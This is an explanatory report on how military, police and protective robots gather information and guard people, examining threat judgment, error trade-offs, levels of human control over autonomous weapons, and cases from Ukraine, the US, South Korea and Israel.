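# Military and security robots in reconnaissance and close protection, and the risks of letting machines judge threats

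## What a threat judgment consists of

Military and security robots are uncrewed machines that armies, police forces and protection services use to scout dangerous places and to guard people and sites. They include drones and robots that drive or walk on land, which military texts call unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs). People steer most of these robots remotely. But software in some of them, and in many of the cameras and sensors around them, already flags particular people or objects as dangerous, and this raises harder problems than driving or walking does.

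Reconnaissance means gathering information about a place or an opponent before people go in or act. Close protection means guarding a particular person against attack, as a bodyguard does. Both depend on threat judgment, the conclusion that a particular person or object is about to cause harm. This takes more than noticing that the person or object is there. For example, a politician is greeting people outside a town hall when a man runs toward her with a dark object in his hand. A guard who has seen the man and the object must still judge whether he is about to harm her.

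### From sensing to response

In this example, a robot with a camera stands beside the politician. Sensing turns the light that falls on the camera's chip into numbers. Other sensors measure heat, sound, speed or shape, and at this stage none of the readings has been interpreted as a man. In detection, software registers that something of a given kind is present, in this case a running person with an object in one hand. Identification establishes who or what has been detected. Here the man may be a stranger, a reporter or one of the politician's own staff, and the object may be a phone or a pistol. Threat judgment is the conclusion that this man is about to hurt the politician. Response is what a person or machine then does about it.

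The five steps are more useful for sorting mistakes than for describing how a bodyguard thinks. A good bodyguard may start moving before he knows what the object is, because responses differ greatly in how much certainty they need. If the man only wants an autograph, stepping between the two people does almost no harm, but shooting him would kill someone harmless.

### Ability, intent and timing

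A threat judgment answers three questions at once: whether a person can do harm, whether he means to, and whether the harm is about to happen. The California Legislature's *AB 392* (2019), which governs when police may use deadly force, includes much the same questions. It defines a threat as imminent if a reasonable officer in the same situation would conclude that someone has the "present ability, opportunity, and apparent intent" to immediately kill or seriously injure the officer or another person. Ability and opportunity together determine whether he can do harm. A man with a knife has the ability, but at thirty metres he lacks the opportunity. The law also excludes fear of future harm, however great the fear and however likely the harm.

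Sensors help more with some of the three elements than with others. They can measure distance and speed, and a clear picture of a pistol largely settles whether its holder could hurt someone. An observer has to infer intent from conduct, words and setting, which is presumably why the statute includes the word "apparent". Judging timing requires a prediction, even if only of the next few seconds.

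The Californian test also depends on what a reasonable officer would believe from appearances, so a judgment can satisfy the law and still be false. Even a sound judgment does not determine the response, because the current text, the California Legislature's *California Penal Code § 835a* (2026), also declares that officers are to use deadly force only when necessary.

Soldiers use a different pair of terms. The Standing Rules of Engagement, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's general orders on when American forces may use force, give unit commanders the right and the duty to defend their units against "a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent". A soldier has only to recognise a hostile act, because it has already begun, but must infer hostile intent from signs. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Tackling Tough Choices* (2016) lists excessive subjectivity and an overbroad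 definition of "imminent" among the shortcomings of the hostile-intent rule. A broader definition lets soldiers look further ahead for possible harm, so more people will seem to be threats.

A system can therefore detect an object correctly and still misjudge the threat. For example, the software may correctly label the dark object a pistol when the man carrying it is a plain-clothes officer running to shield the politician. If nobody has established who he is, the system may wrongly conclude that he is an attacker, and better cameras would not correct that error.

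Human soldiers have made fatal errors of this kind. Gaston (2017) describes civilians in Afghanistan who were killed because they came too close to checkpoints or convoys, ran away when international forces approached, or tended irrigation ditches and crops. The soldiers were often right that a man was running or digging beside a road, but they wrongly assumed that this meant an imminent attack. A machine that recognised digging perfectly would make the same mistake if its designers had built in the same assumption.

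### False alarms and misses

A threat judgment can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm, or false positive, is an alert about something harmless, and a miss, or false negative, is a real threat that raises no alert. The two errors can harm different people. A false alarm could lead a guard to shoot the man outside the town hall when he is only holding a phone, while a miss could leave the politician unprotected if the man is holding a pistol.

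The encyclopedia entry *Rules of Engagement* recounts two disasters that show the same division on a larger scale. In 1983 a suicide bomber drove a truck through the gate of the American compound at Beirut airport and destroyed the Marine barracks, killing 241 servicemen whom the guards were there to protect. An alert that came too late to act on would not have helped them. In 1988 the warship USS *Vincennes*, working under ambiguous rules of engagement, destroyed an Iranian airliner that posed no danger to it, killing everyone aboard, all of them strangers to the people who made the judgment.

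The harm a false alarm does depends on the response it triggers. It may lead to an awkward conversation or a search if the software only calls a guard's attention to someone, but it may kill someone if the alert triggers the use of force. Lowering the threshold, the score above which a detector raises an alert, reduces misses but increases false alarms.

The people who set the balance between missed threats and false alarms are usually on the side that suffers from missed threats. Gaston observes that a broad view of self-defence and hostile intent gives soldiers the flexibility to meet critical threats, but can also make threat designations too broad and raise the risk of civilian casualties. This transfers risk from the people being guarded to everyone near them. It may sometimes be justified, but those who take on the risk have rarely had a say in it.

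### Reconnaissance and close protection

Reconnaissance and close protection differ mainly in how long a judgment can wait. A reconnaissance robot that finds a shape behind a door can usually look again, from another angle or with another sensor, and its operators can call in someone who knows the building. Since nobody is inside the robot, delay ordinarily risks nothing worse than losing the machine. The robot's findings go into a report, where a false alarm does harm later if somebody raids or bombs the building because of it, and a miss harms the team that walks in believing the room is empty.

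Close protection seldom leaves time for a second look. A man running at six metres a second covers fifteen metres in two and a half seconds, and within that time somebody has to see him, judge whether he is a threat and act. Looking again uses up the time in which a response would have worked. The judgment results in an action, taken in a crowd and beside the person the attacker wants to reach.

Reconnaissance generally allows more time for judgment than close protection, though there are exceptions. A scout who has found a moving vehicle may lose it by waiting, and a bodyguard who spots an odd figure at the far end of a square has time to send a colleague over. Guarding a site falls somewhere in between, because a fence and a stretch of open ground can give guards minutes instead of seconds. The time available affects how much a human check is worth, because a person with less time can check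 less.

### Degrees of control

Most official definitions of control come from weapons policy. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), classifies systems by the operator's role in choosing targets. An operator actively controls a remotely operated platform from another location. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons are a subclass designed to let an operator step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, matches these categories to more familiar phrases: human in the loop for semi-autonomous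 weapons, human on the loop for supervised ones, and human out of the loop for full autonomy.

The directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers both lethal and non-lethal force but excludes unarmed platforms, so an unarmed patrol robot that marks passers-by as suspicious falls outside its categories. Classifying such robots requires two more degrees of autonomy: patrolling a programmed route and raising an alert automatically.

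| Degree of control | What the machine does by itself | What happens with the running man |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Carries out commands | An operator sees him on a screen, judges him and responds |
| Programmed route | Moves and films | The robot films him in passing, and a guard has to notice him |
| Automatic alert | Detects, and calls attention | Software marks him, and a guard judges him and responds |
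| Human in the loop | Prepares a response and waits | Nothing happens to him until a person approves |
| Human on the loop | Judges and responds | The machine acts unless a person stops it in time |
| No human | Judges and responds | The machine acts, and nobody is watching |

The words "in time" are the most important in the row for human on the loop. If the machine responds within a second and the supervisor needs two to understand the scene, the supervisor can only watch, and the arrangement is in practice the same as having no human.

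A "human in the loop" may also have less of a role in judging threats than the phrase suggests. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, alert the operator to them, rank the selected ones and time the shot, as long as the operator still decides which targets to select. The label therefore applies whether the operator formed the threat judgment or only agreed to one that software proposed.

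The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect victims of war and promote the law of armed conflict, defines autonomous weapons in nearly the same way as the Pentagon. Its paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes them as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The paper explains that once a person activates the weapon, it applies force when its sensor readings match a "target profile", a general description such as the shape, heat signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. The user cannot determine in advance whom or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where.

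For the town hall, a profile might be "anyone who runs at the politician with something in his hand". Whoever wrote it would have made a threat judgment about a type of event, perhaps months earlier, rather than about a particular man. The sensors would then be used to determine whether a given man fits the profile. The American directive makes a similar distinction. It allows an operator to select a particular formation of tanks as a target group, but does not count a model of tank as one.

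These categories describe how people run a machine at least as much as what the machine can do. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in Just Security, gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. Anduril has marketed the drone as able to fly the whole mission under supervision, with an "operator on the loop". But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still had to make the final decision on each target. The same drone can therefore fit two rows of the table, and an order or a software setting may be enough to move it from one to the other.

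The official wording is changing. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report of June 2026, describes a revised targeting doctrine that anticipates a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". That would move the human from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that a memorandum President Trump signed on 5 June requires the Pentagon to update the directive. No replacement had been published by early December, so the 2023 definitions are still the ones to use.

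Another defect of a single scale of control is that it does not separate moving from judging. The ICRC (2019), writing about robots in general, described autonomous robots as those that operate without human intervention, based on interaction with their environment. A legged robot that climbs stairs, steers round furniture and finds its own way back to its charger fits that description, yet a person may be watching its camera images the whole time and making every threat judgment. Calling a robot autonomous is therefore unclear unless the task is named. In its 2026 paper, the ICRC holds that autonomous navigation alone does not make a system, even an armed one, an autonomous weapon. A land mine does meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, although it cannot move and contains no AI, because after someone lays it and leaves, the next weight on the plate sets it off.

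## Reconnaissance by military and police robots

Armies and police forces send robots ahead of people to find out what is in a building, a tunnel, a wood or a stretch of road. The robot sends its sensor readings by radio, satellite or cable to a person in a safer place, who interprets them. People still do most of the work of identifying what the sensors detect and nearly all of the work of judging whether it is a threat, but jammed links and a shortage of operators are pushing developers to automate parts of both tasks.

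### What the robots carry and who interprets it

According to *The Emerging Role of UGVs* (Tarasov, 2026), military reconnaissance robots typically carry day and thermal cameras, acoustic sensors, radar and laser rangefinders. Thermal cameras show warm bodies and engines in the dark, and acoustic sensors help to locate a gun by its sound. A rangefinder measures the distance to the object centred on the operator's screen, which is most of the information needed to calculate the object's coordinates. The sensors can cost more than the vehicle, which Tarasov counts among the main obstacles to wider use.

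Ground robots are much slower than aerial drones, but they can wait in one place for long periods. The Insider's *Robots in arms* describes the Plyushch, a Ukrainian tracked robot that can stay in ambush for four days while its operators monitor enemy movements. Such a robot is also harder to detect than a team of human scouts. The Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Ukraine's 'Future Force' Interview Series* adds that ground systems can work under cover and in dense terrain, where aerial drones may be ineffective or too exposed.

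The person driving the robot often has to interpret its video as well, and the video can be poor. Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine bomb-disposal technician writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, recalls steering a robot toward a suspected bomb in Afghanistan in 2013. None of its four cameras clearly showed what the tracks were about to hit. Every few metres he stopped, switched feeds and tried to reconstruct the scene from four grainy images. He took nearly forty minutes to get the robot down a shallow ravine, while the rest of his team sat exposed.

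The operator then passes his conclusions to other people, who may act on them without seeing what he saw. The Insider reports that Russian troops near Kostiantynivka advanced in vehicles under fog, expecting it to hamper Ukrainian drones. A ground robot's sensors detected the column, and pilots of small attack drones received its coordinates and struck it. An aerial drone might have missed the column. But coordinates give only a location, and a pilot flying a drone toward them through fog may have little chance of noticing if the vehicles had been misidentified.

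### The scale and mix of work in Ukraine

Ukraine and Russia operate more ground robots than anyone else, and Ukraine publishes far more about its own. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026) covers the start of the year to 20 August. The pace has risen since. LB.ua's *Наземні роботи Сил оборони вперше виконали понад 30 тисяч місій за місяць* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives 31,398 missions for October, up from 7,511 in January, and its monthly figures total about 171,000 for the first ten months.

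These totals are more reliable as a guide to scale than as exact counts. UA.News' *In September, Mission Control recorded more than 1.8 million mission results* (2026) cites a different ministry tally of nearly 168,000 ground-robot logistics missions between March and 1 October, while the monthly series adds up to only about 124,000 for the same months.

The ministry's 100,000 missions were all logistics and evacuation, not reconnaissance. Robots delivered ammunition, food and water, and brought back the wounded and the dead. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that in the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a battalion devoted to ground robots, about 95 percent of robot tasks are logistics and evacuation and 2 percent are combat. That leaves about 3 percent for everything else, including minelaying and reconnaissance.

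An officer at Ukraine's Army Command gave The Insider a very different breakdown for ground robots in general: 47 percent logistics and evacuation, about 25 percent engineering, and the rest combat and "special objectives". The two sets of figures may differ because they cover different units or sort the same work differently. Neither set lists reconnaissance separately. The ministry data in UA.News include nearly 3.6 million reconnaissance reports, but these come from drone operators generally, and ground robots appear by name only under logistics. No figure appears to exist for the share of ground-robot missions that are reconnaissance.

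Even an accurate count of reconnaissance missions would understate how much observation the robots make possible. Tarasov points out that most military ground robots have some reconnaissance function simply because they carry sensors and a data link. In March 2026, for example, a Ukrainian robot returning from a supply run came upon a group of soldiers, one of them wounded, and carried him out. The ministry presumably recorded the trip as a supply run, but someone watching the video had to identify the soldiers, and a supply robot's operator may not have been trained to do that.

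The main argument for using these robots is that they save lives. Bidochko describes a soldier trapped near Russian positions for 33 days, whose comrades lost six robots trying to reach him before a seventh brought him back. Losing six rescue teams would have been a catastrophe. The evidence that robots reduce casualties overall is weaker. Rivero writes that, according to the Ukrainian General Staff, they have reduced casualties by up to 30 percent, but Bidochko attributes what looks like the same number to a 2024 General Staff model of what systematic use could achieve. In either case, most of the benefit would come from supply and evacuation.

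### Armed robots and how much they do alone

Some robots are built to both scout and attack. Ukraine's defence ministry approved the Tanchik Droid 12.7 in July 2026 for reconnaissance and for destroying light armour, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine wants robots doing 100% of frontline logistics* (2026). The crew of such a robot can identify a target and fire on it without first reporting to a separate shooter, who might have questioned the identification.

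The Ukrainian landing on the Kinburn Spit, a strip of sand at the mouth of the Dnipro, drew more attention than any other mission of this type. An uncrewed boat ran onto the beach and lowered a ramp, and a robot with a machine gun drove ashore and fired at a target inland. Bidochko identifies the weapon as a remotely operated module with an AI-assisted targeting system. Newdick (2026) writes in *Ukraine Lands Armed Robot Ashore In Russian-Held Territory Via Drone Boat* that robots of this family usually have software that helps detect, track and engage targets. Neither account establishes whether the software or the operator found this target.

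The date and purpose of the landing are also uncertain. The brigade announced it on 13 July without giving a date, and Axe (2026) places it on 25 June. Newdick notes that Russian troops had reportedly withdrawn from the spit in June and that it was unclear whether any had returned, so the mission may have been reconnaissance, a demonstration of the technology, or both. The landing shows that Ukraine can put an armed robot on a hostile shore, but it is poor evidence of how such a robot would fare against defenders.

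Defence24's *28 robots for an assault* (2026) relays Russian claims that 28 Ukrainian robots attacked near Lyman, apparently on 28 October. Eighteen supposedly carried pairs of anti-tank launchers, two carried automatic grenade launchers, and eight were rolling bombs. Russian channels say that reconnaissance spotted the vehicles and drones then destroyed them. As of 6 November, the Ukrainian command had not confirmed the attack. Defence24 adds that in any operation on this scale, each operator would see the terrain through a camera close to the ground and would need a drone overhead to understand what was happening around the robot.

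None of this involves robots fighting on their own. Bidochko reports that the chief executive of Ark Robotics, a manufacturer, estimates that no more than 1 percent of the technological systems used in combat are truly autonomous. This is one company's guess, covers more than ground robots, and depends heavily on what "truly" means, but it is consistent with other evidence. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) describes ground robots as mostly remotely operated, with autonomy limited so far to specific tasks "such as highlighting identified enemy positions".

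Software that highlights a position does part of the identification, even though it does not drive or shoot and nobody would call a robot autonomous for having it. A tired operator is likely to look first, and perhaps only, at the highlighted position.

### From a lost link to automatic recognition

Remote control works as long as the operator can see a usable picture and send commands. The war in Ukraine has made both harder, which leads fairly directly to pressure to automate.

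Many early robots had a control range of two to five kilometres, Bidochko writes, while supply and evacuation routes now run 15 to 20 kilometres through the zone that enemy drones watch. At a typical top speed of 15 kilometres an hour, a 20-kilometre route takes at least 80 minutes in each direction, and the operator needs a working link the whole time. Missions can take far longer; one robot near Pokrovsk needed 12 hours to fetch a casualty from about 12 kilometres away.

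Every available link has a weakness. Hills, buildings and jamming interrupt radio, and Rivero mentions that Ukrainian units also suffer from their own side's jamming. Fibre-optic cable is immune to jamming, but it limits how far the robot can go, and a blast or rough ground can cut it. Starlink, the American satellite internet service, reaches much further, but its uplink often cannot carry continuous video from a combat robot even without interference. Since mid-2026, Russia has also fielded systems designed to jam Starlink's frequencies. Units switch between these links depending on distance, terrain and conditions.

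When the video fails, the operator can no longer steer safely, and the robot may stop in a crater or on an open road, where enemy drones can find it. Letting the robot carry on or turn back by itself would help, but it would have to navigate without GPS, which the enemy also jams. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) lists jam-resistant communications and AI-based visual positioning among the areas where technical progress is concentrated.

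A robot that keeps moving without its operator must also avoid hazards, so its software has to tell a crater from a shadow and a mine from a stone. On these roads, an attack drone waiting beside the track or a soldier in a tree line may be just as dangerous, and developers who want their robots to survive will want software that recognises those too. Bidochko lists identifying "hazards and potential threats" as a single current priority. Detection alone can be enough to identify a hazard, but judging whether a person is a threat also depends on that person's intentions, which a camera cannot establish.

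Even when the link is perfect, the shortage of operators is a reason to let software judge what deserves attention. Each additional drone generally needs another operator, Bidochko reports, so a large fleet will need software that lets one person supervise several machines. A person can steer only one robot at a time and watch only a few video feeds carefully. Someone responsible for six therefore needs to know which screen to look at, and software can help only if it has a rule for what counts as important. Automatic alerts also save bandwidth, since a short message with the location of a detected person needs a tiny fraction of the data that video does.

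Many of the parts needed for automated reconnaissance already exist. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes small add-on modules for target recognition and navigation. They consist of chips with software and sometimes a camera, and manufacturers can fit them to drones or to gun turrets on ground robots. Ukraine has also updated DELTA, the system its forces use to share information and plan operations, with AI that automatically detects enemy equipment, as Censor.NET reported in *DELTA system to be implemented at all levels of Defense Forces*.

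Some of the pressure to let robots judge threats when they lose contact can be relieved in other ways. Better relays and automatic switching between links would keep the operator in contact for longer, and a robot that loses contact can retrace its route, which requires no threat judgment. A scout can also store its pictures until someone is able to look at them. The problem is hardest for armed robots. Once the link is lost, either the robot holds its fire and becomes useless just when the enemy is jamming it, or the software fires without anyone to check its decision. An army under pressure may find it hard to accept a robot that holds its fire.

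Some of the people who run these machines still insist on human control. Mykola Zinkevych commands the Ukrainian ground-robot unit that took two surrendering Russians prisoner in 2025. He says in *'Robots don't bleed'* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko) that a human must always make the final decision, and asks how anyone could be sure that AI would distinguish a friend from a foe. He does want many more robots, and wants them soon.

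### The United States and China

The U.S. Army is still mostly at the exercise stage. Its *Innovating warfighting* describes engineers at Fort Hood training with robotic vehicles that can reconnoitre, breach obstacles and lay smoke. In it, an officer says the goal is for robots to lead the initial wave. Breaking Defense (2026) reported in June on a brigade that breached successfully in an exercise, though its commander would have benefited from more mature technology. Procurement has been harder. The Army cancelled its Robotic Combat Vehicle, and its new robotics office, Mission Autonomy, has prioritised combat engineering, fires and logistics but not reconnaissance, although clearing a route or choosing a target depends on it.

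There is little public evidence about China's use of reconnaissance robots. Robot Today's *Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, a trade article, says that the Chinese army is using robot dogs costing about $3,000 in urban-warfare exercises. If that price is accurate, a commander could afford to send one into every doorway. It is unknown how much of the observation the operators do themselves and how much they leave to software.

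### Police robots and the objections to them

Police reconnaissance usually means inspecting a room, a vehicle or a suspicious package. More than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams (police units for sieges and other armed confrontations) in the United States and Canada use Spot, a four-legged robot made by the American company Boston Dynamics. Spot is about the size of a large dog, can climb stairs, and carries cameras and other sensors, including ones for hazardous gas. The operator can use it to see what is in a room before anyone has to enter.

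A strong argument for sending a robot in first is that it keeps officers out of gunfire. In Massachusetts in 2024, someone shot a Spot robot that police were using, and those bullets might otherwise have hit an officer. The suspect may also benefit, since an officer who is not standing in the doorway has less reason to fear for his life and can wait. The number of teams using Spot shows that police find it useful, but not how many injuries the robots have prevented.

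The same robot is more contentious when the buyer is Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports immigrants. In 2026 ICE committed $1.3 million to buy four Spots with accessories, according to contracting documents reported by Scripps News. The package includes cameras, sensors for radiation and toxic gas, and a five-foot arm for seeing on top of closets and bunk beds and into some crawl spaces. The stated uses are investigating illicit tunnels at the southwest border and other places that may be dangerous to people. In *ICE plans to buy robot dogs made in Mass*, a WBUR report published by NHPR, ICE says the robot gives officers more information and may let them resolve an incident without immediately sending anyone in, but does not replace officers or human judgment.

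It is hard to see a serious objection to sending a robot into a tunnel that may be full of bad air. In a home, however, a robot arm that lets an officer check the top bunk for an armed man also puts a government camera in somebody's bedroom, possibly above a frightened child. Will Owen of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group, told Scripps News that he worried about privacy and about adding to the terror that immigrant communities already face, and that he expected to see the robots at protests. Even when a robot makes a search safer for the officer, it can frighten the family whose home is being searched.

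ICE has not said where or when it will use the robots or what training their operators will get. In FedScoop's *ICE plans for robodogs met with concern by privacy experts*, privacy advocates ask how long the agency will keep the footage and whether it will run facial recognition on it. Facial recognition matters most for threat judgment, because it would let a robot used to inspect rooms identify the people in them, without any visible change to the robot. Boston Dynamics forbids weaponising its robots or using them to intimidate, but Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says that during an operation the practical check is the agent holding the controller.

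### What officers want from automatic video analysis

More robots mean more video, and police already have more than they can watch. For *Designing Multi-Robot Ground Video Sensemaking with Public Safety Professionals*, Zhou, Park and colleagues (2026) worked with six police agencies to find out how software should help. They first surveyed and interviewed five officers with 7 to 22 years of experience. Four of the five described fast-forwarding through hours of footage at eight or sixteen times speed to find a few relevant seconds. Watching several feeds at once was worse. One detective could put four videos on the screen but could not fully make sense of each.

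The officers wanted a single overview that put the most urgent events first, with a map, a timeline and a way to search by appearance. They cared more about shoes and trousers than about faces, because people quickly change jackets after a crime but seldom change their shoes. They wanted people to keep making the decisions, and an alert without an explanation was of limited use to them. One captain said, "I need to know why it thinks this is evidence." All five officers preferred modest, accurate help to fuller automation, which might only replace watching with checking.

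Their reasons have a good deal to do with context. A parked van may be making a delivery or waiting for a burglary, and a gathering that is normal on a public square may look like loitering on private land. The list of events worth noticing also took some negotiation. The researchers began with 40 candidates, drawn from 13,234 campus crime records and ten video collections, and ended with 38 types of event in four grades of priority. Holding a weapon ranked as an emergency and wearing a face mask stayed in at the lowest grade, while climbing a fence was dropped. Another group of officers might well have chosen differently, and software built on either list would apply that group's opinions on every patrol.

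Zhou and colleagues then built a tool that analyzes robot video with a large language model able to interpret images. They tested it on 20 patrol recordings in which student actors performed 156 scripted events. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its alerts that were correct with the share of events it detected, was 15 percent higher overall than that of Google's Gemini 2.0, and 23 percent higher at night. Nine professionals who tried the tool said it reduced their manual work and that its written explanations gave them more confidence, but they also worried about false alarms and privacy.

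The first worry seems well founded, because the frequency of events in the test favored the software. The video contained 156 events in about ten hours, or roughly one every four minutes. An ordinary night patrol may go hours without one, and every alert during those hours is false. The sample was also small, and all the officers in the first study came from one state. The added confidence is not wholly reassuring either, because a written reason helps an officer only if he can check it against the picture. A fluent but mistaken reason may persuade him more than an alert alone would.

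## Robots in close protection and guarding

Guarding covers three jobs: patrolling a perimeter, stopping an incoming weapon, and protecting a person as a bodyguard. Manufacturers and news reports often fail to distinguish them. Robots already patrol perimeters, but people make nearly all the threat judgments. Automatic systems shoot down missiles without human approval. The best-known robot bodyguard has so far appeared only in a promotional video.

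### Patrolling a perimeter

Spot, the robot dog that police send into dangerous rooms, appeared on the grounds of Mar-a-Lago, Donald Trump's Florida estate, days after he won the American presidential election in November 2024. It belonged to the Secret Service, which guards American presidents. According to the BBC's *'Do not pet'*, the robot is unarmed, has patrolled alongside agents, and either is steered by an operator with a joystick-like device or follows a programmed route. *Are Robot Dogs the Future of White House Security?* (Masters, 2024) reports that the agency had introduced Spot in Washington that July under a programme called Autonomous Systems and Technical Robotic Operation (ASTRO).

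The Secret Service's robotic dogs at Mar-a-Lago are more autonomous in walking than in guarding. According to an official in NewsNation's *Robotic dogs are patrolling Mar-a-Lago to help protect Trump, Secret Service confirms* (2024), the robots can carry thermal and zoom cameras and equipment for detecting bombs and chemical threats. The agency refuses to discuss specific capabilities, so the robots may also have software that marks people as suspicious, but there is no public evidence of it. As far as outsiders can tell, an agent identifies and judges threats.

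Ron Williams, a former Secret Service agent who now runs a security firm, told the BBC that the robots can cover much more ground than people alone. That advantage shrinks if an agent has to walk beside each one, though an escort is useful if someone tampers with the robot. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, pointed out that a squirt of hairspray would stop the cameras from working correctly. An agent on the spot would see who had done it, while a distant operator might see only a blurred picture.

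The agency also keeps small camera drones in four weatherproof boxes on a Treasury Department building next to the White House, as the Los Angeles Times article *Trump says his ballroom will house a drone port* (2026) revealed in September. They are unarmed and take off on officers' orders. Hundreds of American police agencies use drones this way, often with AI software that helps the aircraft dodge obstacles or track targets, which is a different task from choosing them. Trump has also published AI-generated pictures of a much larger drone port, with missile-carrying aircraft, on top of his planned ballroom. Drone experts called the idea outlandish, and the White House has not disclosed which drones it would use or what for.

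Fixed cameras around the White House play a larger part in judging threats than any of these robots. FedScoop's *Secret Service reveals new surveillance system amid slowdown in privacy impact assessments* (2026) describes Helix, a system that combines surveillance video, face recognition and licence-plate data. The Secret Service says it runs face recognition only on "people of interest", whom its intelligence division selects and enters by hand. The software therefore looks for people whom staff have already decided deserve attention, perhaps for reasons that no longer hold, and a match means only that a face resembles one on the list. The agency acknowledges that it cannot fully mitigate the risk of false matches. It has not published a precise definition of a person of interest, and Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute asks whether attending a protest would be enough.

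Commercial patrol robots work much as Spot does at Mar-a-Lago. The Arizona television station ABC15 filmed Asylon Robotics' DroneDog guarding a construction site. The robot, which can also bark, leaves its kennel for programmed patrols, and a person monitors every one. When there is an alert, a person takes over and steers it to the scene.

### Armed sentries

A few countries have installed robotic sentry weapons on perimeters. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems*, a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes these weapons as turrets that can automatically detect and track targets and, potentially, fire at them. It identified only three models: the SGR-A1 and the Super aEgis II from South Korea, and the Sentry Tech from Israel.

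All three turrets search for people with ordinary and infrared cameras. The Super aEgis II can supposedly lock on to a human-sized target at three kilometres by day and 2.2 kilometres at night. But the turrets recognise targets mainly by heat and movement, and SIPRI concludes that they cannot tell civilians from soldiers.

When they detect a person, the SGR-A1 and the Sentry Tech can reportedly only alert an operator, who takes control, warns the person over the turret's audio equipment, watches the reaction and decides whether to fire. The SGR-A1 needed at least two people, an operator and a commander. DODAAM originally designed its Super aEgis II to carry out every step itself, including the spoken warning. Prospective buyers worried that it might make mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DODAAM offered it with a human in the loop, with a human on the loop, or with no human supervising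 at all. With a human in the loop, an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the command to shoot. DODAAM said every user at the time had chosen this option.

Encouragingly, the customers themselves asked for a human. But the turret can still work without one, and a customer who chose the strictest setting in peacetime might choose a looser one in a war.

SIPRI found that South Korea had never fielded the SGR-A1 robot in the Demilitarized Zone between the two Koreas, because the 1953 armistice prohibits deploying weapons there. People often cite the robot as guarding the border, but SIPRI listed it as already retired in 2017. The South Korean army tried it out in Afghanistan and Iraq. The Los Angeles Times' *Israel deploys remote controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022) mentions that South Korea uses remote-controlled guns along the border, but these may be other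 weapons, or may be positioned just outside the zone.

The armistice now seems less of an obstacle. South Korea is rebuilding a guard post inside the DMZ that it demolished under a 2018 agreement with the North. Asia Business Daily's *Accelerated Restoration of Demolished GPs* reports that no soldiers will be stationed there in peacetime. Cameras, laser scanners and radar that can see through foliage will keep watch around the clock. The post will also have remote-controlled machine guns and grenade launchers, so a soldier elsewhere will presumably still decide whether to fire. Completion is due in 2029.

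According to Stars and Stripes (2026), the defence ministry also wants to cut the number of soldiers at the border guard posts from 22,000 to 6,000 by 2040, and expects AI-enabled surveillance to replace many of those removed. Even if the software controls no weapons, the remaining soldiers will depend more on its alerts to know where to look, and a person who triggers no alert may cross unseen.

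Israel has the longest documented experience with turrets of this type. Michigan Public (2016) described a windowless room at Nahal Oz, on the Gaza border, where soldiers watched live video day and night and controlled a camera and a machine gun on a watch post a couple of miles away. They had to tell farmers leading donkeys from suspected Hamas militants on motorcycles. In the West Bank, the Los Angeles Times found soldiers in a guard tower firing tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets by remote control over the Al Arub refugee camp. The army called this a test. Residents said the turrets had repeatedly drenched the camp in gas, and one shopkeeper had stopped opening his windows.

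On 7 October 2023 Hamas attacked the Gaza turrets, which were part of a $1.1 billion barrier. Its drones dropped explosives into some of the turrets and into the generators of communications towers, while snipers fired at surveillance cameras and exposed ammunition boxes, according to the Middle East Institute. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Israel failed to anticipate Hamas* (2025) reports that the Israeli army and the Shin Bet security service say their intelligence failed because they relied on technology at the expense of people.

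Turrets that fire by themselves could keep working after an attacker had cut the link to the operator, but only with a working camera and an intact gun, and Hamas targeted both. They would also have had to make the judgments about donkeys and motorcycles on every ordinary day before the attack. Israel has not abandoned the remote-controlled version. Middle East Eye, citing Israeli Army Radio, reports that the military was preparing to install its "See-Fires" turrets, used on the Gaza fence since 2008, at checkpoints in the West Bank.

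### Stopping an incoming weapon

Machines already judge threats entirely on their own when the threat is a missile. Active protection systems, fitted to tanks and other military vehicles, detect an incoming projectile by radar or by its infrared or ultraviolet light, calculate its speed and path, and destroy it before it hits. SIPRI counted 17 models in 2017, seven of them in use. All were designed to fire without human approval, because there is no time to ask for it. A system that reacts in 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it is launched from at least 400 metres away, while one that reacts in half a millisecond can stop a missile launched from within ten metres.

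People accept this degree of automation partly because the judgment is unusually easy. Few harmless objects approach a tank at missile speed on a collision course. Speed and path are therefore enough to establish ability, intent and timing, and the system never has to interpret a person's conduct. The response can still hurt people near the vehicle. SIPRI cites a report that Israel's Trophy system caused no civilian casualties in Gaza in 2014, but adds that little is known about how such systems affect bystanders and friendly troops.

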